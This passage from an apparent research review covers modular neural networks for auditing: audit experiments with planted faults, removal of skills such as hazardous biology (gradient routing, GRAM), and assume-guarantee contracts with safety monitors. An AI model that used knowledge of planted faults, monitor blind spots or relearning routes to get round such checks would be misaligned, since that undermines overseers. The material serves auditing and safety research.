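If the second group does better than the first, having blocks to work with helps auditors even when the blocks mean nothing. The third group's lead over the second would measure the value of real separation, and any lead the fourth has over the third would measure the value of names. A few modules should have wrong names, to test how often names mislead auditors.

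The modular and non-modular networks should learn from the same data and end up equally good at ordinary tasks. If the modular network is weaker, the experimenters can stop training the other one earlier. They should train each kind many times, since the modules that form can vary from run to run. Before the audit, they should also measure how well each module performs its assigned role.

Experimenters should use the same examples to plant each fault in both kinds of network. Some faults should belong to one module's job, such as a mistake in arithmetic, and others should involve the router or several modules at once, because a test with only single-module faults would favour the modular network. Some networks should have no fault. Before the audit, the experimenters should check that each fault shows up equally often in both kinds of network. It would be better to mix the faulty examples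 throughout training than to add them at the end, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a short final round of training may leave traces that make a behaviour unusually easy to find.

Auditors shouldn't know which faults exist or whether their network has one. They will see whether it has modules, so the people who score their reports shouldn't know which kind of network was audited. No auditor should be given the same fault twice.

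Every group of auditors should get the same amount of time, or the same number of tokens if the auditor is an AI agent, and the same computing power. Learning how to use the modules should count towards these limits.

If auditors get ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, they can list nine faults that don't exist and still get full marks. Allowing three guesses, and penalizing auditors who report a fault in a sound network, would be closer to real auditing. Auditors should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, which tests whether they understand the fault or have only noticed it.

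The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the success rates of two groups are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

audits for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. For an improvement from 35 to 50 per cent that comes to about 166 audits per group, and more if several audits use the same network. AI agents could manage this, since AuditBench ran 896 audits for each set of tools. Human auditors are scarcer, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so they would probably have to check a small sample of the results.

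## Removing or replacing a module as a test

Researchers can test separation without human auditors by ablating the module that supposedly holds a skill and checking that the network loses only that skill. They then check that brief retraining does not bring the skill back.

A network can fail at biology because it no longer contains the knowledge or because something stops the knowledge from reaching the output. The retraining check helps tell these apart, since a few examples may undo a blockage, whereas learning a subject takes many. But any network will learn biology if it is trained on enough of it, so researchers need a comparison. They usually use data filtering, which means taking the subject out of the training data and training a network from scratch on the rest. A removal has worked if the network without its module relearns the subject about as slowly as the filtered network learns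 it. Researchers also compare removal with unlearning, which adjusts a finished network until it does badly on the subject.

Richard Ngo proposed pruning modules that form on their own. The removal methods below instead reserve part of the network for a subject during training, so researchers know which part to remove.

### Controlling what each text can change

After each batch of examples, training works backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to block parts of this backward pass for chosen examples. If a layer produces activity a, and the current example has a mask m, the layer passes on

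m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no learning signal through. The sum equals a whatever the mask is, so the network's answer doesn't change. When m is 1, the example can adjust the weights that produced a. When m is 0, it can't adjust them through that layer.

Their simplest test used a network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the rest. A separate decoder, trained to redraw every digit from the second 16 numbers alone, succeeded with 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. A code learned from only one set of digits can normally be used to redraw the other set too, so the separation came from the routing.

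Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to remove a skill from a small language model trained on children's stories: predicting stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons, routed the gradients from chosen words in these stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. They then retrained it on 64 forest stories to see how much of the skill came back. When every forest story was labelled, data filtering resisted this retraining best. Retraining reversed most of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once the researchers allowed for its general loss of quality. When some forest stories were unlabelled, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining, though it made the model worse at other stories.

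Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to what they call absorption. Labelled stories teach the extra neurons about forests. When an unlabelled forest story arrives, those neurons are already active and help predict it, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. They also tested DEMix, an older design in which one expert handles forest stories and another handles everything else. Its forest expert never runs on an unlabelled forest story, so the other expert learns to predict it. Removing the forest expert removed the skill only when every story had a label.

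A larger test shows how much damage the repair step can hide. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "DNA" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the prediction error more on ordinary web pages (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). After 32 training steps on web pages and a brief retraining on two biology texts, the error was 0.03 above its original level on web pages and 0.18 above it on biology. The neurons mattered more to biology, but the rest of the model depended on them until the repair.

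Removing a module can also be a way to remove a goal. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to either of two kinds of square on a small grid, with one expert for each kind. When the agent used only the expert for the wanted kind, it headed for that kind, even in places where the training signal had never identified the squares. With labels available 5 per cent of the time, this method did about as well as other training methods with labels at six times that rate.

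### Reducing what leaks into the other weights

Blocking the learning signal at a layer's activity has side effects. It disturbs the adjustments to earlier layers, and the weights that carry the activity onwards can still change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems by calculating every adjustment normally and then cancelling those to weights that the example must not change. They sort the training texts into three groups:

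- Texts labelled as the target subject can change only the reserved weights.
- Texts labelled as something else run with the reserved weights switched off, so the network practises working without them.
- Unlabelled texts run through the whole network and can change all of it.

Shilov and colleagues measure leakage by estimating how many target-language tokens an ordinary model would need to learn as much as the remaining weights learned from unlabelled text, then dividing by the number of unlabelled tokens. In one experiment, they trained a model on English and Spanish stories and aimed to remove its Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a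 model trained on filtered data learns normally from every text the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The researchers also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that had learned from Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. For comparison, a weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

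| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Removing the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

Removal clearly worked better than unlearning, and it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its advantage over the weak filter is less certain, because the model with reserved weights was slightly worse at everything, by about as much as if it had received 5 per cent less training, and a weaker model may also relearn more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

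### A core with several removable modules

A developer may want to offer virology to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from the public. With filtering, each combination of subjects needs its own training run. GRAM, by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, aims to provide all the combinations from one run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, replace each MLP with one large core and a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

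h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, each other E is an auxiliary module, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router. During training, the label on the data determines which modules run, and afterwards the developer decides.

Training uses two kinds of batch:

- A core batch contains general text. The core runs and learns from it. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module runs and learns as well, so that the core works whether modules are on or off.
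- An auxiliary batch contains one restricted subject. The core and that subject's module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time.

In the main experiment, a module joined 20 per cent of core batches, and the core learned from 50 per cent of auxiliary batches. The core is therefore trained directly on virology, though always with the virology module running beside it. Letting it learn from more of these batches makes the model better at virology but weakens the separation. The design doesn't guarantee that the core ends up with no more knowledge than a filtered model, so Roland and colleagues have to test this.

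### Expressing a loss as training time

Prediction errors on different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues convert them into shares of training, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for their rebuilt language model. They call the result the compute ratio:

compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach this model's error) / (steps in the baseline's full training)

The baseline is an ordinary network trained on all the data. Suppose it trains for 10,000 steps and reaches an error of 2.70 on virology papers at step 4,000. If GRAM has the same error on those papers with its virology module off, its ratio is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. A successful removal should match the ratio of a filtered model, which is above zero because much of any virology paper is ordinary English.

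The first experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. GRAM's average ratio was 0.95 on the topics the researchers kept and 0.94 on the core topics, compared with 0.96 for filtering on both. When they kept only stories about alien encounters, both methods scored 0.99 on those stories, while on stories about deadlines GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Filtering needed five networks to produce the five combinations that GRAM produced with one. The separation persisted with 20 modules, though the core ratio was only about 0.88.

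### Four specialist subjects

A harder test used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The data included about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included scientific papers in the same format, so a module couldn't score well just by recognising that format.

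GRAM roughly matched filtering on the core, the kept subjects and the removed ones, using a fifth of the training compute. To test relearning, the researchers retrained each model on about half a million tokens of a removed subject. This reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method, while GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. This was a small amount of retraining, and Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partly with much more.

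LoRA adapters did as well as GRAM in this test. These are small add-ons that engineers train on one subject at a time, after the core model is trained and its weights are frozen. Because the core is never trained on the restricted subjects, the separation is stricter than GRAM's, and it doesn't need a new pretraining method. When several modules were on at once, the LoRA model got worse on every subject, whereas GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four on, even though training had never combined them.

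When only half the data was labelled, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. In this version, every module runs and learns on unlabelled text. Absorption would explain the result, but Roland and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly. This result may be the most useful one for an auditor, since nobody can label every dangerous passage in a large collection of web pages.

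In the last experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As the models grew, filtering removed more of the baseline's ability, probably because a larger baseline learns more subject-specific knowledge. GRAM and LoRA followed the same trend. The evidence is weakest at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, where each method was run only once. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score was also far from the trend, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their training settings.

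### Experts that never shared data

An engineer can avoid leakage by never training the shared parts on the restricted data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this so that organisations can contribute to a model without handing over their text. It starts with a frozen public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner copies the model's MLPs, trains the copies on private text while the frozen originals run beside them, and returns the copies as an expert. The owner also trains a list of numbers that determines when the router uses that expert. The complete model has eight experts, including the public one, and runs four for each token.

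Leaving out an expert guarantees the removal of its data, because no other weights learned from that data. (An optional final step tunes the router on public texts that resemble each private set, so a faint indirect influence could remain.) But the guarantee covers the data and not the skill. Scores from Shi and colleagues show the difference. The middle rows are for ordinary models that started from the public one and trained further on a single dataset:

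| Model | News writing | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 76.0 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| Trained further on news | 77.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 42.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 |
| Trained further on code | 45.1 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| FlexOlmo with all eight experts | 80.7 | 48.5 | 17.2 |

When the researchers left out the news expert, news writing got worse and other scores hardly changed. But the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, so most of the skill was never in the news expert. Training on the mathematics data alone raised the coding score from 1.1 to 15.8, so removing the code expert would probably leave a model that can still write some code. So whichever dataset is removed, an auditor has to test for the skill itself.

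### What a successful removal doesn't examine

In the 800-million-parameter version of GRAM, each module has about 49 million parameters. Most of the network, including all the attention layers, is a core that is always on, like the shared parts of EMO. Removing a module shows what the network loses, but not what else the core can do. If nobody labels texts on manipulating people, for example, the core learns that skill and every removal test still passes.

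Removal also acts on the module as a whole. The virology module might hold knowledge about vaccines and knowledge about making viruses more dangerous, and switching it off removes both. When a trusted laboratory switches it back on, an auditor knows no more about how it works than before.

These tests also don't show which part of a skill the model has lost. Roland and colleagues found that removing a module increased the error mainly on a small set of specialist words, while Shilov and colleagues saw a broad increase across their biology texts. A model that predicts protein names poorly may still reason well about an experiment once a prompt supplies the names. Both groups measured prediction error rather than performance on dangerous tasks, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could restore some of the lost ability by putting the missing information in the prompt. Roland and colleagues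 also don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Dividing a classifier by its classes

Replacement is a more demanding test than removal, because the new part has to work with the old ones. Software engineers have tried it mostly on classifiers. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, divide a trained image classifier into one module per class, extending a method they published in 2020 for fully connected networks. To make the module for cats:

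1. They run the network on pictures of cats and drop every unit that is never active.
2. They show it a similar number of other pictures and restore some of the dropped units, since a module that had only seen cats would call everything a cat.
3. They merge all the other outputs into a single "not a cat" output, and remove units that serve only that output.

To classify a new picture, every module outputs a yes or no, and the most confident yes determines the class. Across nine networks, this method was on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than the originals, with losses ranging from 0.1 to 6.7 points.

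The modules were far from separate. Pan and Rajan compared each module with the network it came from, using the Jaccard index (the connections in both, divided by the connections in either). The average was 0.63, which means that a module for one class kept roughly 63 per cent of the network's connections. Two modules of that size must share at least 26 per cent of the network's connections. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) applies the index to pairs of modules instead, and counts a high value as an advantage because modules that share connections take up less space when an engineer combines them, but an auditor would prefer a low value.

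Pan and Rajan then combined modules in new ways. Pairs of modules from the same network distinguished their two classes 2.5 points better on average than networks trained from scratch for that task. Pairs from networks trained on different image datasets did 12.1 points worse, because neither module had learned to reject the other's class. Adjusting the modules further with examples of that class reduced the gap to 7.6 points.

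Pan and Rajan also tried to repair a fault like one in Google's photo app, which had once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google had responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan trained a network on 202 classes, including people and gorillas, and replaced its gorilla module with one from a better network. Accuracy over all classes rose from 26.0 to 27.2 per cent, and they conclude that replacing modules can solve the problem. Their results don't establish this, because the "faulty" network was just one that had trained for less time, and they report only overall accuracy, not how often either version mistook a person for a gorilla. It is also odd that removing the gorilla module lowered accuracy by 2 points. Removing a module can add errors only on pictures that it had classified correctly, which would lower accuracy by at most about half a point if the test had equal numbers of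 each class.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, are harder to divide because they use the same weights at every step. Their units are also seldom exactly at zero, so researchers can't rely on dropping the inactive ones. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each unit's typical activity on examples of a class with its activity on other examples. This comparison can be made separately for each step, which proved necessary for networks with several outputs. Dividing the networks reduced accuracy by 0.6 per cent on average. Models with replaced modules were 7.2 per cent less accurate than models trained from scratch, though translation scores rose slightly.

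### Training a classifier to come apart

MODA trains a network so that it will divide more cleanly. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, (this is Tuan Ngo, not Richard) minimise

error + L_affinity + L_dispersion + 0.3 · L_compactness

The first two added terms compare the activity two pictures cause in a layer. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the same units are active in the same proportions and 0 when the pictures share no active units. Suppose two pictures of cats produce activities of (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) in three units, and a picture of a lorry produces (0, 3, 0). The cat pictures have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0 to the lorry picture. The affinity term rewards high similarity within a class, and the dispersion term rewards low similarity between classes. The compactness term penalises activity in general,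 so that fewer units are active. Each module then contains the units that are active for at least 90 per cent of the pictures in its class.

For one network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Ngo and colleagues compared MODA with three other methods. Sizes and overlaps are shares of the original network's weights, and none of the combined modules had any retraining:

| Method | Module size | Overlap between two modules | Accuracy of combined modules |
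|---|---|---|---|
| MODA | 2.7% | 1.4% | 94.5% |
| MwT, which also trains for modules | 52.2% | 50.5% | 47.9% |
| GradSplitter, which divides a finished network | 58.7% | 55.3% | 94.7% |
| INCITE, which divides a finished network | 52.0% | 51.0% | 73.8% |

MODA's modules were very small and lost little accuracy compared with an ordinary network, which scored 95.2 per cent. MwT's modules were meant to have some retraining after being combined. The overlap of 1.4 per cent is about half of a module, since a module is only 2.7 per cent of the network. Nearly all of this sharing is in the early layers. Any two modules shared more than 99 per cent of each layer's weights in the first three layers, but less than 0.15 per cent in the last three convolutional layers.

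Ngo and colleagues also replaced one module at a time in a weak classifier with a module from a stronger one. They report an average gain on CIFAR-10 of 12.0 points for the replaced class and 3.5 for the others. On photographs of house numbers, the replaced class gained only about 3 points on average. The new module also needs a small extra layer to make its score comparable with the others, and training that layer uses examples of every class. In CIFAR-10 classifiers that had trained for too long, the replaced class gained 10.1 points on average and the others 0.3, so the new module probably caused the improvement. In classifiers that had trained too little, the gains were 14.0 and 6.8 points. The extra layer probably caused some of that improvement, since classes whose modules had not been replaced also improved. Training the extra layer without replacing a module would show how much.

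### How far a class resembles a skill

Classes are much easier to separate than most skills. Every picture in these collections has one label, and each label has its own output, so an engineer can remove a class even from an ordinary network by deleting its output, much as Google did. Skills such as deception and long-term planning have no outputs of their own. Translating into a particular language, Imtiaz and colleagues' motivating example, is closer to a skill.

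The shared early layers also suggest that a class module is not a complete skill. The network detects the same edges and textures to recognise cats and dogs, and the modules separate only near the end. If the early layers handle dark photographs badly, every module cut from that network will too, and replacing the cat module would at best correct the fault only for cats.

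## Building assurance of a system from assurance of its parts

An auditor who finds every module in a system sound still can't conclude that the system is sound, because each module may behave well only on certain inputs, and the other modules may not supply those. Engineers deal with this by writing contracts, which state what a module guarantees if its inputs meet specified assumptions. Most research on contracts for neural networks concerns aircraft and vehicles, where a whole network is one component and the others are ordinary software.

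### The assume-guarantee rule

The simplest rule for combining contracts needs two components. If one component guarantees a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the other guarantees A, then the pair guarantees P. Write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system containing component M and satisfying A also satisfies P. The rule is then

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

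where M₁ ‖ M₂ means the two components running together, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. The benefit is that nobody has to examine the combination. Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million states between them.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies this reasoning to a car with automatic brakes. P is the property that the car stops within three seconds if the traffic light is red. M₁ is the brakes and the car, which must stop within three seconds if the camera module outputs "red". M₂ is the camera module, a neural network, and A is the assumption that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red. Established tools can check M₁, but M₂ is much harder to check because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

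Their solution is to guarantee the network's answers only for pictures close to its training examples. An algorithm groups training examples that are close together and have the same label. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives this label to every input within a certain distance of the group's centre. They had already tried this on a small network that takes five numbers about a drone and a nearby aircraft and advises the drone whether to turn. They obtained proofs for 177 regions, though in 52 of these the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. In one region, the network always advises against turning as long as the five inputs differ from the centre by no more than 0.28 in total. The proof therefore covers a difference of 0.1 in two of the inputs, but not in three. Because there is no guarantee outside the regions, the system needs a guard that detects such inputs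 and switches to a safe action.

### Working out what the network must guarantee

This approach left open exactly how guarantees about regions of pictures relate to the safety of the whole system. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction, starting with everything except the network and calculating what the network would have to do for the system to be safe.

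The example system steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these estimates to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. Dividing both distance and angle into three bands gives nine possible estimates.

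The model of the controller and the plane allows the network to give any estimate at any time, however wrong. An algorithm finds every sequence of events that ends in a violation and traces it back to the last estimate that could have prevented it. Forbidding those estimates gives the weakest assumption, A_w, which for any perception component N satisfies

M₁ ‖ N is safe if and only if N satisfies A_w

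The assumption is therefore no stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the plane is to the right of the line and pointing right. Only a left turn is safe, and the controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one, "right of the line and pointing straight", and "on the line and pointing right". The last two are wrong but harmless. The paper gives error rates for TaxiNet based on 11,108 pictures. Multiplying the rates for distance and angle implies that the network's estimate in this situation would be exactly right about 31 per cent of the time and safe about 74 per cent. An auditor who measured only accuracy would understate the network's safety, but the estimate would still be dangerous in about one case in four.

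Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, since they would have had to model the camera, the light and the weather. They propose enforcing it instead, with a monitor that checks the estimates and aborts when one breaks the assumption. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so they calculated a stricter assumption that refers only to estimates. This works because the modelled plane starts on the line and every command has a fixed effect, so the sequence of estimates determines where the plane is. For example, if the first estimate causes a right turn, the plane must now be right of the line and pointing right, and the monitor aborts unless the next estimate causes a left turn. The model has no wind, so if a gust pushed a real plane sideways, the position implied by the estimates could be wrong.

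The assumption for the monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and plane. With 101 distance bands, the counts are 301 and 92,709, and calculating the assumption took less than a minute and a half on a laptop.

When Păsăreanu and colleagues added the monitor to a model of the full system, the plane never broke either safety rule. But the chance of an abort approached 100 per cent as the journey got longer, though it rose more slowly with a more accurate network. The proof shows that the system stops before it breaks a rule, but not that it reaches the end of the taxiway. The model also ends at the abort, so what the plane does afterwards needs a separate safety argument.

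### Adding up failure rates

Few neural networks can guarantee anything every time, but failure rates can also be combined. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the events in which each of three components fails, then

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃)

If a system works whenever its three components all work, and each component fails at most 1 per cent of the time, the system fails at most 3 per cent of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. With component failure rates of exactly 1 per cent, at least one component fails 2.97 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, 1 per cent if they always coincide, and 3 per cent if no two ever coincide.

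The result holds only if engineers measured each component's failure rate on the inputs that the other components actually produce. Suppose a route planner fails 1 per cent of the time in tests on exact positions, but 8 per cent of the time on the slightly inaccurate positions that the camera module supplies. The limit on the system's failure rate is then 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 per cent. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise insist that engineers keep the assumptions of a probabilistic guarantee when they combine it with others.

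A failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per decision or over a series of decisions. A system that fails on 3 per cent of decisions has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent decisions.

Establishing a system's failure rate can take more tests if an auditor tests the parts instead of the whole system. To be 95 per cent confident that a component fails at most 1 per cent of the time, an auditor needs 299 tests without a failure. Three components need 897 tests to limit their total failure rate to 3 per cent, and because each conclusion could be wrong, the guaranteed confidence in that limit is only 85 per cent. Testing the complete system 99 times without a failure establishes the same limit with 95 per cent confidence. Evidence about parts is worth the extra testing when several systems use the same part, when only one part changes, or when a proof covers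 inputs that nobody could test.

### Gaps in the contracts

A contract has to be precise, and many skills have no precise definition. An engineer can measure a plane's distance from a line, but no formula defines a fair summary or a misleading answer. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argue that this problem is inherent to machine learning, which developers need exactly when they can't express the desired behaviour in code without relying on data. The taxiway method derives its requirement for perception from the controller, so no one has to define good perception. That works because the controller is small enough to model completely. No such model is available when a module's output goes to another large network or to a person.

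Even a precise contract can fail when the inputs change. The camera module may meet its contract in every kind of weather its developers tested, and then be used in snow, which they didn't test. The assumption behind the components' guarantees is then no longer true, even though no component has changed. A monitor helps only if it can detect the change from the information available to it.

Another gap is information that the contract doesn't mention. A score's later digits can carry extra information, as in the concept networks that leaked facts about the label, and a contract that covers only the rounded score would miss it. A module can also leave out useful information. If a camera module is 40 per cent sure that it sees a pedestrian but reports only "no pedestrian", the vehicle can hit someone even if the planner reasons correctly from that report. Within a language model, one layer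 passes the next a long list of numbers with no agreed meanings, so an auditor would have to work out what they mean before writing a contract for them.

Two contracts can also depend on each other. The camera's estimates may be accurate only while the plane is near the centre line, and the plane may stay near the line only while the estimates are accurate. Both contracts would technically be satisfied by a plane that is lost on the grass with useless estimates, since neither assumption is true. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that circular rules of this kind need an inductive argument. One such argument goes step by step through time:

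1. The plane starts near the line.
2. If it is near the line at step t, the estimate at step t is accurate.
3. If the estimate at step t is accurate, the plane is near the line at step t + 1.

Together these show that the plane stays near the line. The argument needs both the first statement and the move from one step to the next.

### Accidents without a broken part

Some faults arise only when parts are combined. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls an accident caused by such a fault a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. Her example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced false signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early.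 The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their requirements.

In assume-guarantee terms, the software's assumption was that a signal from the legs meant a landing, which the legs did not guarantee. Comparing the two contracts could have revealed the mismatch, but only if somebody had written down that the legs could send false signals. Testing each part more thoroughly against its own requirements would not have helped. Leveson therefore separates reliability (meeting requirements) from safety (avoiding accidents). A part can also be unreliable without making the system unsafe, if the system is designed to fail into a safe state.

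Machine learning adds ways for parts to become dependent on one another. Sculley and colleagues at Google call this problem entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input change and the model is retrained, the weights on all its other inputs may change too.

Improving one part can make the whole worse. Suppose three classifiers vote on ten yes-or-no questions. Classifier A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 wrong, B gets 4 and 5 wrong, and C gets 6 and 7 wrong. No two are wrong about the same question, so the majority is always right. Engineers replace A with a better version that gets only question 4 wrong. B also gets question 4 wrong, so the majority is now wrong on that question. The replacement would satisfy a contract that only required A to reach a certain accuracy. Sculley and colleagues warn of this effect in systems that combine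 several models, and of a similar effect when one model learns to correct another. If a distance sensor reads 2 metres too high and a model has learned to subtract 2 metres from its readings, repairing the sensor makes the final answer 2 metres too low.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. A change to the model can disrupt a system that nobody thought to test. Modules inside a language model are in a similar position, because each one adds its output to a shared stream that all later layers can read.

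Interactions are easier to control when engineers design the system to limit them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to this kind of design. The system divides the airspace into sectors that don't interact and strictly controls how aircraft pass between them. It also keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. This is evidence for separation, but only when the links between parts are designed as carefully as the parts. Adding a protective part can also create a new interaction, so a monitor for a neural network needs the same scrutiny as any other component. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

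### What contracts make easier

Contracts are useful even when they don't add up to a proof of safety. One benefit is that engineers can replace a part without checking everything again. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, point out that formal checks of a whole system may have to start from scratch after even a tiny change. They define a contract as a pair (D, Ω), where D is the set of inputs that the contract allows and Ω is the set of acceptable combinations of input and output. A contract (D₁, Ω₁) refines another contract (D₂, Ω₂) if

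D₁ ⊇ D₂, and Ω₁ ⊆ Ω₂ for all inputs in D₂

The new contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much, so any component that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one.

Suppose a camera module guarantees an error of at most 1 metre in daylight. A replacement that guarantees half a metre in daylight and at dusk refines the old contract, so the rest of the system's safety argument still holds. A replacement that guarantees 20 centimetres, but only in dry weather, doesn't refine it, even though it is more accurate. Sharf and colleagues also prove that if two components in a chain satisfy their contracts, the chain satisfies the combined contract. Their tools check contracts efficiently but require the components and contracts to be linear, which excludes ordinary neural networks. For a neural network, engineers usually have to test for refinement, and they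 can turn the old contract into regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did.

Contracts also help locate faults. When a system gives a wrong answer, an engineer can look for the first module whose inputs met its assumptions but whose output broke its guarantee. If every module met its contract, the fault is in the contracts themselves. On the Mars Polar Lander, this search would have led to the mismatch between the legs and the software.

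Version control keeps these arguments valid as the parts change. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of any signal that other models use until engineers have fully checked the new version. The frozen copy can go out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money. Zheng and colleagues want to version the contracts too, so that each stays matched to a particular model, its training data and its conditions of use.

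### An agenda for larger models

The October 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues, 14 specialists in software testing, verification and related fields, sets out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that use large general-purpose models. They argue that a safety-critical system can use such a model without developers first verifying it. They would build the assurance around the model, with explicit descriptions of objects and events at its boundaries and contracts for what crosses them. A monitor would watch those contracts and, if necessary, give control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

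They identify four unsolved problems: turning vague requirements such as "maintain a safe distance" into statements that a machine can check, ensuring that the system's description of the world is accurate, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping the safety argument up to date after deployment.

The third problem is the closest to the auditor's. Good results for perception, planning and monitoring do not by themselves show that the complete system is safe, and Zheng and colleagues say there is not yet a principled way to combine proofs, test results and field data. They oppose reducing these to a single confidence score, because a proof about a simplified model and a low failure rate in tests support different claims. They would record what each piece of evidence depends on, so that engineers need to renew only the affected evidence after an update.

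The paper proposes starting with tasks that have a clear test of correctness, such as checking translated code against the original. The next step is to combine the evidence for a complete system, followed by work on systems that can maintain their safety argument while operating. Direct verification of large models comes last, and would begin with small models that have limited jobs. The paper reports no experiment showing that the full scheme works. It calls for benchmarks that test whether a safety argument still holds when engineers replace a component or the environment changes. Existing competitions mostly compare tools for verifying individual networks or the controllers built from them.

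## What self-driving systems show about modular assurance

The taxiing aeroplane had one neural network among ordinary software. Self-driving cars have many, and companies have put quite different arrangements of them on public roads. Real accidents involving these cars can therefore show whether having separate parts helps people work out what went wrong.

### Pipelines, single networks and hybrids

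The older self-driving design is a pipeline of modules. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning picks a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering and braking. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant design, with neural networks increasingly used inside the modules. As with contracts, the fixed interfaces let engineers check and replace one module at a time.

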